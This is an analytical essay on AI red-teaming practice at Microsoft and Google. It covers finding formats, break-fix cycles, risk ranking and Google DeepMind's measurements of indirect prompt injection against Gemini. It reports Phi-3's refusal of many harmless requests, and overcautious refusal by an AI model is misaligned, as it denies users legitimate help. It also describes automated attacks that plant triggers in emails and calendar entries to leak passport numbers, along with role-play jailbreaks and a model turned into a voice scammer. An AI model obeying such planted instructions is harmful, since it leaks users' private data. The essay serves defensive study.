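One attack can combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts. In one operation, the testers used prompts in languages with little training data to learn the names of an application's internal Python functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script and extracted private user data. The format records these steps together as one attack path, unlike Rehberger's list for Husky AI.

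### Planning backwards from the harm

Impact comes last in the format, but the red team starts with it when planning an operation. The testers decide which harms could plausibly occur in the real world and then work out how someone might cause each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this approach is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack methods.

For example, a tester of Husky AI who starts with pixel-level attacks may never think of the engineer's SSH key, while one who starts with "the service accepts a wolf as a husky" has to consider altered pictures, brute force and a swapped model file. In the red team's experience, simple attacks such as handwritten prompts often work as well as methods that compute an optimal input from the model's internals, sometimes better, and most commercial products don't give outsiders the access that those methods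 need.

The testers choose which harms to test for by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help write short stories or summarise patient records, and an invented detail matters far more in a patient record. The system's capabilities also determine which attacks are worth testing. Large models can often read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to hide a forbidden request. A small model that can't read base64 can't follow the hidden request, so testing it this way would waste time.

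The method requires someone to imagine the harm first, which Bullwinkel and colleagues admit is hard. Part of the red team's work is to explore harms that no benchmark covers yet. To find out whether a model could run scams, for example, the testers got it to accept the task, gave it a list of persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Nobody was selling such a product, so a team that tested only finished products would not have examined it.

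### Two very different findings

Bullwinkel and colleagues published five cases in the format. The two below have almost nothing in common except that both systems use generative AI.

| Part | Video application | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | A service that processes video with generative AI | A model that turns text into images |
| Actor | Adversarial user | Average user |
| Tactics and techniques | Reconnaissance by active scanning; initial access through a public-facing application; privilege escalation by exploiting a flaw | Access to the model through its ordinary interface |
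| Procedure | Scan the application's services, craft a malicious video playlist, upload it, and watch the response for details of internal resources | Describe people without giving their gender, generate 50 images per prompt, and label the genders by hand |
| Weakness | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Model bias |
| Impact | Unauthorised gain in privileges | Images that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

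In *server-side request forgery*, an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common tool for processing video. The attacker's file was a playlist, a short text file listing the locations of a video's pieces. FFmpeg could follow the addresses in it to machines inside the company's network, which accepted requests from the server but would have refused them from the attacker.

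The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with any future flaw. The AI model played no part in the attack, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

One of the testers' prompts for the image generator described a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss. It didn't specify their genders, so the model had to choose them. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary doesn't establish a pattern, so the testers generated 50 images for each prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues show four of the images but don't report counts or a repair.

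### What the format makes comparable, and what it hides

With both findings in one format, a company can search all its teams' findings for products with the same weakness and check whether one repair would help them all. It can list every finding that results in leaked data, whichever team made it. It can also look for gaps, such as a product that testers have attacked many times but never used as a confused or distressed person would.

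The format fits some findings better than others. An engineer can use CWE-918, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, to work out what kind of fault to look for. "Model bias" adds little to the test result. Three of the five published cases list insufficient or improper safety training as the weakness, which gives a product team little guidance on what to change.

The tactic labels have a similar problem. In another case, testers played users in distress, including some who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. The record lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, though a distressed user isn't trying to evade anything. Counting findings by tactic would group these conversations with deliberate attacks.

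A more serious gap is that the format doesn't show how certain a finding is. One malicious playlist that works proves that the video service has a flaw, and an engineer can repeat the attack. But when a model produces harmful output, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers often don't know how likely the prompt is to produce the same result again, why it worked, or whether the output counts as harm, which takes a detailed policy to decide. Even 50 images give only a rough estimate. If about half of them show a woman, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points. A failure that occurs once in 100 images would not appear in about 60% of batches of 50.

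Adding a field for the success rate would not be enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, examined a published comparison of two *jailbreaks*, methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the better-looking method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and counted as successful if its best attempt worked, while the other had one scored attempt. If a single attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

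1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%, so a method that fails 99 times in 100 can look almost perfect.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

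Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. Its true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate is 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that one system is safer, even though their true rates are the same.

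Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying three things before comparing success rates: what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. They don't ask for this when testers only want to show that a failure is possible, as in much red teaming, because one reproducible example is then enough. A team could add these three specifications to the format, along with the number of attempts and the judge's error rates.

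The published cases, like Rehberger's list, have no field for an owner. They also leave out severity and status, though Microsoft may well record all three elsewhere.

### Who finds and who fixes

Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks. Product teams are responsible for mitigating them and have the resources to do so. Partner teams run the safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts for comparing models. The Office of Responsible AI helps the red team define categories of harm, such as hate speech or content about self-harm, under the company's internal Responsible AI Standard.

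Testers who don't have to repair a product have less reason to overlook a flaw that is hard to fix, and they can move on to the next product while the engineers work. Keeping benchmarks separate from red teaming makes sense because a benchmark can compare many models with little effort but covers only harms that someone has already defined. Red teaming takes more human effort but can discover new harms, which may then be used to build a new benchmark.

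Separating testing from repair has drawbacks. Microsoft's later article *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says that by the time a red team finds a design mistake, engineers have largely built the system, and the repair may mean starting the design again. It also says that lessons tend to stay in the report on one product, even though an attack on one agent often works on another with small changes. A common format makes such reports easier to compare, but engineers still have to see them.

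When different teams find and fix problems, they also need to decide who checks the fixes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company handled this for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The Sensitive Uses team, which reviews high-impact products, worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks: jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable results. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added protections. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request already gave permission, and it can't access data that the user can't access.

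Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" but publishes no figures. The people who built the protections also ran the evaluations. Microsoft has assessment teams review the results before a release, which is useful but a weaker check than a new attack.

The red team couldn't attack every product. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods overlap only in part, and one operation can cover several products, but most releases must have gone ahead without a dedicated red team operation. Microsoft relies on the product teams' own assessments and on central measurement for these releases. A central catalogue of dozens of risks, aligned with Microsoft's severity levels for AI flaws,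 helps the teams describe problems consistently.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare their arrangement with one where testers also make repairs, so the case for it rests on reasoning and experience rather than measurement.

### Break-fix cycles

Microsoft's answer to the gap between finding and fixing is to repeat both. In a *break-fix cycle*, testers attack a system, developers repair it, and the testers attack the new version. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of language models small enough that the smallest runs on a phone. Each round had five stages:

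1. The developers collected examples of safe behaviour, including some written in response to the red team's earlier findings.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary training data so that it stayed useful.
3. They ran benchmarks and chose the most promising versions.
4. The red team attacked those versions.
5. The developers used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what to work on in the next round.

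The red team worked independently of the developers and chose its harm categories from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, so these categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data. It played both a low-skilled attacker, who asked directly for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who used encodings and well-known jailbreaks or led up to the harmful request over several messages. The red team automated much of this with PyRIT, software it had built and published, and people checked PyRIT's scores.

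After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Few companies' accounts of their red teaming include a measured result. This one shows that findings reached the people who could act on them and that the repairs worked on those prompts. It doesn't show how the models would handle new attacks, because feedback from the same red team had shaped the training data. Haider and colleagues also compare the finished models with models that had no safety training, rather than with models after one round, so they don't separate the effect of repeating the process from the effect of safety training itself.

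The repairs had the side effect of making the models refuse some harmless requests. On a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. Meta's Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, with 81.5% and 2.4%, so a model can refuse that many harmful requests without refusing as many harmless ones as Phi-3-medium did. A search for harmful output would not have revealed this side effect, which is a good reason to have a separate team run benchmarks.

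Some weaknesses remained in Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model. In the red team's tests, it refused most direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but testers who drew it into a role-play over several messages still got violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect any round of testing and repair to be the last. They also warn that a repair can create a new risk, and suggest that continual purple teaming may work better than a single round of red teaming.

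A cycle of testing and repair is practical only if retesting takes little effort. RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, lets engineers turn a red team's finding into an automatic test that runs whenever they change the product. Engineers write and run the tests, and treat a failure like any other bug. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the AI Red Team told CyberScoop that, for flaws reported in Microsoft's own products, the tool had cut the time needed to reproduce, patch and retest them from a week to hours. He did not say how many cases this covered, but the claim is plausible because much of this work consists of trying variants of the same attack.

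Because a model may respond differently each time, RAMPART can run a test repeatedly and require, for instance, that an action be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold may be sensible for detecting when a repair has stopped working, but it would be far too low for release if the other 20% of runs leaked customer data. The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad the failure is and how many people use the product.

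### Does scale refute multiplying impact by likelihood?

Risk managers traditionally multiply a threat's impact by its likelihood and deal with the highest scores first. NVIDIA's hazard score similarly multiplies frequency by other factors. For very large systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, instead advises product teams to set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may call for human review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

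The argument rests on scale. Suppose that a system handles two billion interactions a day and fails once in a million:

2,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,000 failures a day.

A team that sees "one in a million" may rate the likelihood as very low, calculate a low risk score, and put the threat at the bottom of its list. That would be a bad mistake with 2,000 failures a day.

But the mistake lies in what the team multiplied. One in a million is the chance of failure per interaction, and the company cares about harm per day. If n is the number of interactions per day, p the chance of failure in each and I the average harm per failure, the expected daily harm is

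n × p × I.

The team left out n. When n is included, multiplication gives the threat its full weight, so the arithmetic is an objection to careless use of the method, not to the method itself.

The two approaches can still disagree when the team does the sum properly. Suppose that one failure causes 100 units of harm and occurs once in a million interactions, while another causes 1 unit and occurs once in a thousand:

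| | Severe failure | Mild failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm per failure | 100 | 1 |
| Expected harm per day | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Multiplication ranks the mild failure ten times higher than the severe one, while Microsoft's rule puts the severe one first. If the mild failure is a slightly wrong recipe and the severe one encourages someone to kill themselves, most people would side with Microsoft. They might say that no number of bad recipes equals a death, in which case the figure of 100 was wrong, or that a company must prevent some harms whatever the total. Microsoft takes roughly the second view when it tells teams to define actions that a system must never take. This is a value judgement that doesn't depend on the number of interactions.

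There are two better reasons than scale to distrust likelihood. First, ordinary tests can't measure very small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs, a team would need about three million runs without a failure. Second, attackers don't choose their inputs at random. A prompt that no ordinary user would type has a likelihood near zero until someone publishes it, and then thousands of people may use it the same day. Impact is usually easier to judge in advance, so it is a more stable basis for priorities.

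An agent that can send mail, move money and delete files will face many severe threats, and teams cannot rank these by impact alone. They will also have to estimate frequency, even if only roughly.

They also need that estimate to plan the response, which depends more on the number of cases than on the rate. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 2,000 daily failures, the company needs about 333 hours of work a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The same one-in-a-million rate would be manageable in a smaller service. Microsoft's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day, which would mean about 50 failures and a day's work for one reviewer. If both failures were labelled "rare" and sent to human review, the process would probably collapse in the larger service. A threat register should therefore record the expected number of cases per day next to the probability,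 and update it as the product grows.

### From a guide for two professions to a company-wide process

Microsoft was ranking AI threats by severity, not likelihood, long before 2026. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide for security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlapped. It was meant to help the two groups discuss threats without learning each other's profession.

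The first half of the guide consists of questions for both groups, such as how they would know if someone had tampered with their training data. The second half, mainly for data scientists, describes individual attacks. Each entry lists defences, and most also give a fixed severity and compare the attack with a conventional one. For security engineers unfamiliar with targeted data poisoning, for example, the guide compares it to an intruder planting malicious software on a machine and staying in the network. It rates the attack "critical" for every product, although poisoned data could ruin a medical model and hardly matters for a toy like Husky AI.

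The guide also divides work between teams in places. Marshall and colleagues describe membership inference but class it as a privacy issue, so the privacy team leads the response. Security staff therefore know about the attack and that it isn't theirs to handle. The published ontology doesn't make this division.

The guide's priorities are dated because it predates prompt injection. It calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a newer page of advice for other organisations, still recommends the guide for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data. A reader who followed only that recommendation would get good questions about training data but little help with malicious instructions hidden in an email.

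In February 2026, Microsoft extended its Secure Development Lifecycle, the company's security process for software development, to include AI. The new guidance covers threat modelling, monitoring, AI memory protection, agent identity and access rights, model release, and safe shutdown. Microsoft wants security staff and engineers to do the threat modelling together and to revise requirements as they learn. If this works, engineers will find many design mistakes before the red team tests the system, which would reduce the main drawback of separating testing from repair. More than 3,000 engineers have attended workshops on threat modelling for agents, though Microsoft doesn't report whether their products have had fewer flaws since.

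Microsoft says the process is not a checklist, because AI systems vary too much for one list of requirements. That is reasonable for design advice, but it makes compliance harder to track, because a governance team can count completed items more easily than it can assess judgement. The common format for findings helps because it standardises how teams describe a problem while leaving them free to choose the remedy.

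### The External Red Team Alliance

Some tests need knowledge that the company lacks. When the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, it had to recruit fluent speakers to test it by hand, and it did not test in depth any languages with little training data. A remark may also be harmful because of local politics or slang that a translator would miss.

In July 2026, Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance to bring in such knowledge (*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, 2026). The alliance combines gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents with a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join the red team's work on specialised subjects.

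The gifts come without conditions. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for its existing research on language models. This is a small sum for a laboratory, and although the lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, it also means nobody has to test a Microsoft product or report a finding. Results from this part of the alliance will inform Microsoft's threat models only if someone at the company reads the research and works out which products it affects.

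The network of specialists has a more direct route, because its members can take part in operations. Microsoft hasn't explained how members will record their findings or whether they will hear what the product teams did in response. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already asked how red teams in different organisations could describe their methods and findings so that others understand them. They offered their format as a step towards this, but warned that single frameworks are often too restrictive and encouraged other teams to take only the parts they need. For example, a university group could adopt "actor" and "impact" without using MITRE's labels. But the more freely groups choose, the more work someone at Microsoft will have to do to compare outside findings with the company's own.

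## Google: specialised teams that feed one catalogue of attacks

Google has separate teams for conventional red teaming, machine learning red teaming, model research, threat intelligence and incident response. It has also described what happens to new attacks on Workspace, its office suite, after someone finds them. Each attack goes into a catalogue, gets an owner and becomes training data for the defences. NVIDIA and Microsoft publish little about this stage.

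### Which system gets which test

In 2023 four members of Google's and DeepMind's red teams gave a talk on what they called a "team of teams" approach. Their slides, *AI red teaming tradecraft* (Brunner, Fabian and colleagues), distinguish two activities that people often call red teaming. *Adversarial testing* means running individual attacks with a narrow aim, such as finding prompts that produce toxic text. *Red teaming* means acting out a whole scenario in which a particular attacker has a goal and certain capabilities. Their example is a crime group that coordinates attacks to get past an automated abuse filter.

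Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, expect the engineers who build a product to do the adversarial testing, and the red team to supplement it. In one of their examples, an email service asks a language model whether each message is phishing. An adversarial test would check whether some sentence in the message can make the model answer "legitimate". A red team would act as the phisher, who hides the sentence in white text on a white background, sends the message, and loses nothing if the trick fails. The red team would also check whether anyone at the email service noticed the attack.

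Brunner and colleagues allocate the work by type of system:

| System | Testing |
|---|---|
| Machine learning APIs, which let developers send requests to a model | A classic red team may be enough |
| Model development | A classic red team attacks the infrastructure and supply chain, the machine learning red team takes part in research to anticipate threats, and testers run adversarial tests on the model |
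| Products with a model built in | Classic red teaming, machine learning red teaming and adversarial testing together |

The slides don't give reasons, but Fabian and Crisp give one for the last row. An attack that does little harm to a model on its own can be catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. The rule is a sensible way to allocate scarce specialists. The row on APIs is the most outdated, because an API that lets its model browse the web or run code has most of the problems of a full product.

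Before an exercise starts, the red team defines its goals and rules and identifies the teams that will have to fix what it finds. This settles the question of ownership, which NVIDIA's diagram leaves open. The red team also keeps data across exercises so that Google can judge whether its defences are improving.

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, an undated Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes how results move between teams. Threat intelligence staff study real attackers and pass their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to the red team, which builds exercises from them. The vulnerability management team then writes automated tests for the weaknesses that the exercises uncover, while the detection and response team adds monitoring for the residual risk. The paper reports no measurements of this cycle.

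Brunner and colleagues also sort threats by who causes them. The model may misbehave, the user may attack it, or a third party may take control of it and use it against the user. Indirect prompt injection belongs to the last group, and Google has published enough about it to show how different teams in the company handle it.

### The attacker model for Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measure how easily an attacker could steal private data through Gemini, Google's family of language models. In their scenario, a user mentions a passport number and later in the conversation asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. Gemini calls a function to fetch the email, which comes from the attacker and contains a *trigger*, a text written to make Gemini do something else. The attack succeeds if Gemini then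 calls its email function to send the passport number to the attacker.

Their attacker model is specific:

- **Goal**: get the private data out through a function call.
- **Control**: the attacker can write text that Gemini will retrieve but can't change the user's request.
- **Knowledge**: the attacker may know what the user tends to ask and which functions Gemini has, but not the private data.
- **Access while preparing**: the attacker sees either only Gemini's outputs or also the probabilities behind them.

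Let u be the user's request, d the private data, t the trigger and M the model. Let A equal 1 if the model's output contains a working function call that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the trigger

t* = argmaxₜ E[A(M(u, d, t), d)],

where E is the average over many users' requests and data. The average matters because the attacker has to write the trigger without knowing who will receive it. A trigger that scores well can go to thousands of people unchanged.

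To approximate this, Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts for each scenario, each with its own invented conversation and private data. They tuned triggers on some of these prompts and scored the triggers on 500 others. The success rate is the share of those 500 in which the private data leaked.

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. Gemini always retrieves the malicious text, and the tests leave out the guardrails Google puts around the model in its products. Others make the tests narrower than real life, since the attacker needs only one function call rather than a chain of them.

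### Attacks that improve themselves

The researchers found their first working injections by hand but couldn't keep up with the pace of new Gemini versions. They automated the search in four ways:

- **Actor Critic** uses one model to write triggers and another to suggest improvements, guided by how probable the malicious function call has become.
- **Beam Search** adds random fragments of text to a plain malicious request and keeps those that raise the same probability.
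- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** needs only Gemini's outputs. It writes many variants and drops those whose results look least like the desired function call.
- **Linear Generation** rewrites successful triggers for new situations. It can produce thousands, so the researchers used it mainly to make training data.

They tried the first three on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 12 scenarios that combined passport numbers, social security numbers and password reset tokens with email and calendar functions and two data formats. In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, and a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to make. A crude method that randomly dropped vowels and changed capitals in a weak trigger, keeping the best version at each of 100 steps, raised its success rate on unseen conversations from 4% to 32%.

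### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using the scenario in which an attacker tries to steal a passport number through a calendar entry. They attacked each defence in two ways. In the *fixed* test, they tuned the triggers on the undefended model and then switched the defence on. In the *adaptive* test, they tuned the triggers with the defence already on. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks.

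| Defence | How it works | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections to Gemini, with examples, before it reads the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Scatters markers through the retrieved text and tells Gemini not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
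| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is statistically unlike normal writing | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an injection has occurred | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has a separate model judge the retrieved text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has a separate model judge whether the response fits the user's request, without seeing the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

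An adaptive search discards wordings that the defence stops and builds on those that get through. With spotlighting, Actor Critic succeeded 18% of the time in the fixed test and 82.4% in the adaptive one. A company that ran only the fixed test would have thought spotlighting largely stopped that attack. In earlier experiments, the researchers had found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking a trigger into unfamiliar pieces. This would explain the result, because an attacker who tunes the trigger with the markers in place can find a wording that still works.

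The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence. It did worse in the other eight, even though the adaptive attacker has more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search such a noisy signal that it misses triggers that would work. Against the retrieved data classifier, for example, the adaptive attack succeeded 14.8% of the time, while an old trigger tuned without the defence succeeded 68.2% of the time. The fair score for a defence is therefore the higher of its two attack success rates, and by that standard only the warning and the user instruction classifier did well.

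Neither defence is easy to put into a product. Users sometimes want Gemini to share private information, say with an airline, but the warning prohibits this. The user instruction classifier can easily detect that "send an email" doesn't fit the request "summarise my email". But if the user asked Gemini to forward work emails and the attacker changes only the address, the action still looks plausible. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this classifier blocks legitimate actions, and they think both defences may be fitted too closely to their one-step test.

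They also found that results for one version of Gemini often didn't hold for the next. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting had cut the success rate of all three fixed attacks to 3% or less in an email task. A threat register that marks injection as "mitigated by spotlighting" would therefore need to give the model version and test date.

### Training Gemini to ignore injections

The researchers used their attacks to train Gemini 2.5. They ran the attacks on invented conversations, kept the triggers that worked, and used Linear Generation to produce more of them. To get examples of correct behaviour, they switched on the warning, recorded Gemini's responses, and used the user instruction classifier to remove any that still obeyed the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses and added reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the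 calendar function, so the calendar tests show whether the training generalised to a function it didn't cover.

These are the success rates of adaptive attacks aimed at a passport number:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

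Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success rate. From their numbers, this means percentage points, as the average fell from 89% to 42%. That is a real improvement, but attackers can choose which attack to use, and one who uses TAP and sends a calendar entry still succeeds almost every time.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways and the researchers don't report results for a version of 2.5 without the training. They suspect that the new model's greater ability made it easier to attack. Since early 2024 they had seen Gemini become far more capable without becoming similarly robust, and a model that is better at following instructions is sometimes also better at following an attacker's instructions.

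Before running the adaptive attacks, the team tried 1,799 prompts with triggers tuned on Gemini 2.0. These prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers admit that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Any company that retests a repaired system only with the attacks from its last report runs the same risk, including one that uses break-fix cycles like Microsoft's.

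Layering defences did help. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning accounted for most of the protection, since the same attack had succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning in place.

The software developer Simon Willison doubts that such numbers can ever be low enough. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, which comments on an earlier Google account of these tests, he argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. At a rate of 6.2%, if an attacker sent that trigger to 10,000 people and real conditions matched the test, about 620 of them would lose their data.

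Google's researchers partly agree. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) says that no model is completely immune and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Shi and colleagues also want safeguards around the model, such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. Willison's objection is very strong against filters, which have to recognise an attack to stop it, but weaker against a rule that limits what Gemini can do after it has been fooled.

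### The Workspace catalogue

Google uses both kinds of defence in its products. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and reminders in the prompt to stick to the user's task. Gemini also does not display images from outside addresses, removes suspicious links, and asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting calendar events. The rule on images works even if every classifier misses the injection.

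On 2 April 2026, Google explained how it keeps these defences up to date. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a repeating process:

1. **Discovery.** New attacks come from human red teams, automated red teaming, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and public sources such as blogs and social media.
2. **Cataloguing.** Google's trust, security and safety teams reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to owners.
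3. **Expansion.** A tool called Simula generates variants of the attack. Staff divide these into a set for training and a separate set for validation.
4. **Repair.** Engineers can change a central set of rules quickly, for example to block a particular text pattern. Retraining the classifiers, rewriting the instructions of defences that use language models, and training Gemini itself take longer.
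5. **Measurement.** Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the new defence switched on and then off, and compares the results.

Gavish doesn't trace a single attack through these steps, but a real flaw in Gemini can illustrate them. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, which could make Gemini leak details of private meetings. Google has since dealt with the flaw. Under Gavish's process, staff would first reproduce the attack and find an owner for the problem. A rule could immediately block the exact wording, while Simula generated other invitations with the same purpose to train the classifiers to catch them.

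Google gives every attack an owner and tests each repair by removing it again to see what difference it made. These two steps make the process a working feedback loop and not just a list of known problems. A red team and an outside researcher may well find the same weakness in the same month, and without the check for duplicates, two groups of engineers could end up fixing it.

However, the catalogue is narrower than a threat register. Each entry begins with an attack that someone has carried out or published. Gavish does not mention recording untried threats, failed attacks, or risks that Google has decided to accept.

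*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme just for AI flaws, after Google had paid more than $430,000 for such reports under its older programmes. The new programme covers both security and abuse, but Google asks people to report harmful content through the product's feedback function, which records the model version and context that the safety teams need. Having separate reporting routes is practical, but it can leave one weakness recorded twice, as can NVIDIA's split between security and content red teaming.

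### What the published figures leave out

Gavish's post gives one figure for the process, a 75% boost to synthetic data generation. More training examples may lead to better defences, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks still succeed. Gavish also writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, without giving the rate before or after. Google evidently has these rates, because the simulations produce them.

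A good validation score for Google's defences could also be misleading if Simula makes both the training and the validation examples from the same known attacks. The fall from 92% to 18% nearly misled Shi and colleagues in a similar way. Google's automated red teaming could check for this by attacking each new defence while it is switched on. Gavish describes this red teaming as a way to discover attacks and validate controls, but doesn't specify whether it adapts to every updated defence before release.

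Outsiders also learn little about individual repairs. When Google fixed GeminiJack, an injection flaw in its Gemini Enterprise product, it didn't disclose the technical details, according to SC Media. Noma, the security company that found the flaw, says the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content. Without the details, other companies can't copy the repair or look for gaps in it.

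These figures don't measure how often criminals attack Gemini's users. In April 2026, Google published a first attempt to find out what attackers are doing on the public web. Its staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. They had Gemini sort the results by intent and then checked them by hand.

Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. One sent AI systems to a page that never stops loading. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google didn't find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

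Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and can't include private emails, documents or calendar invitations, which are the main routes into Workspace. A search for familiar phrases would probably miss many triggers like those TAP generates. An injection found on a web page may also never have succeeded.

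The DeepMind experiments suggest that a capable attacker could build a strong trigger for less than $10, while the scan suggests that few people were placing such triggers on public websites in early 2026. A threat model needs both findings, and someone needs to update the second often because Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

### Who is responsible for which risk

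Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), introduced in June 2023, extends the division of work beyond a single company. Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks and assigns each to those who can mitigate it. These are *model creators*, who train or develop models, and *model consumers*, who build products with them.

| Who can mitigate | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with a model's source, excessive handling of user data |
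| Consumers | Denial of service, reverse engineering of the model, insecure integrated components, insecure model output, rogue actions |
| Both | Model theft, tampering with deployment, prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of sensitive data, inference of sensitive data |

Controls for assurance and governance, such as red teaming, apply to everyone. Google's *SAIF Map* arranges the risks on a diagram of data, infrastructure, model and application, with the consumers' part at the top and the creators' part at the bottom. It counts people who fine-tune a model as creators. A bank that buys access to a model and fine-tunes it on its own customer letters therefore also takes on the risk of data poisoning.

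For prompt injection, the framework recommends adversarial training and testing, along with input and output checks. Google can do all of this for Gemini in Workspace because it makes both the model and the product. A bank that builds an assistant on someone else's model usually can't retrain it against injections, but it can decide whether the assistant may send emails or move money. The list names both parties without dividing the controls between them, so each could assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Separate companies have to divide the controls in their contract, since they have no shared manager to settle disagreements.

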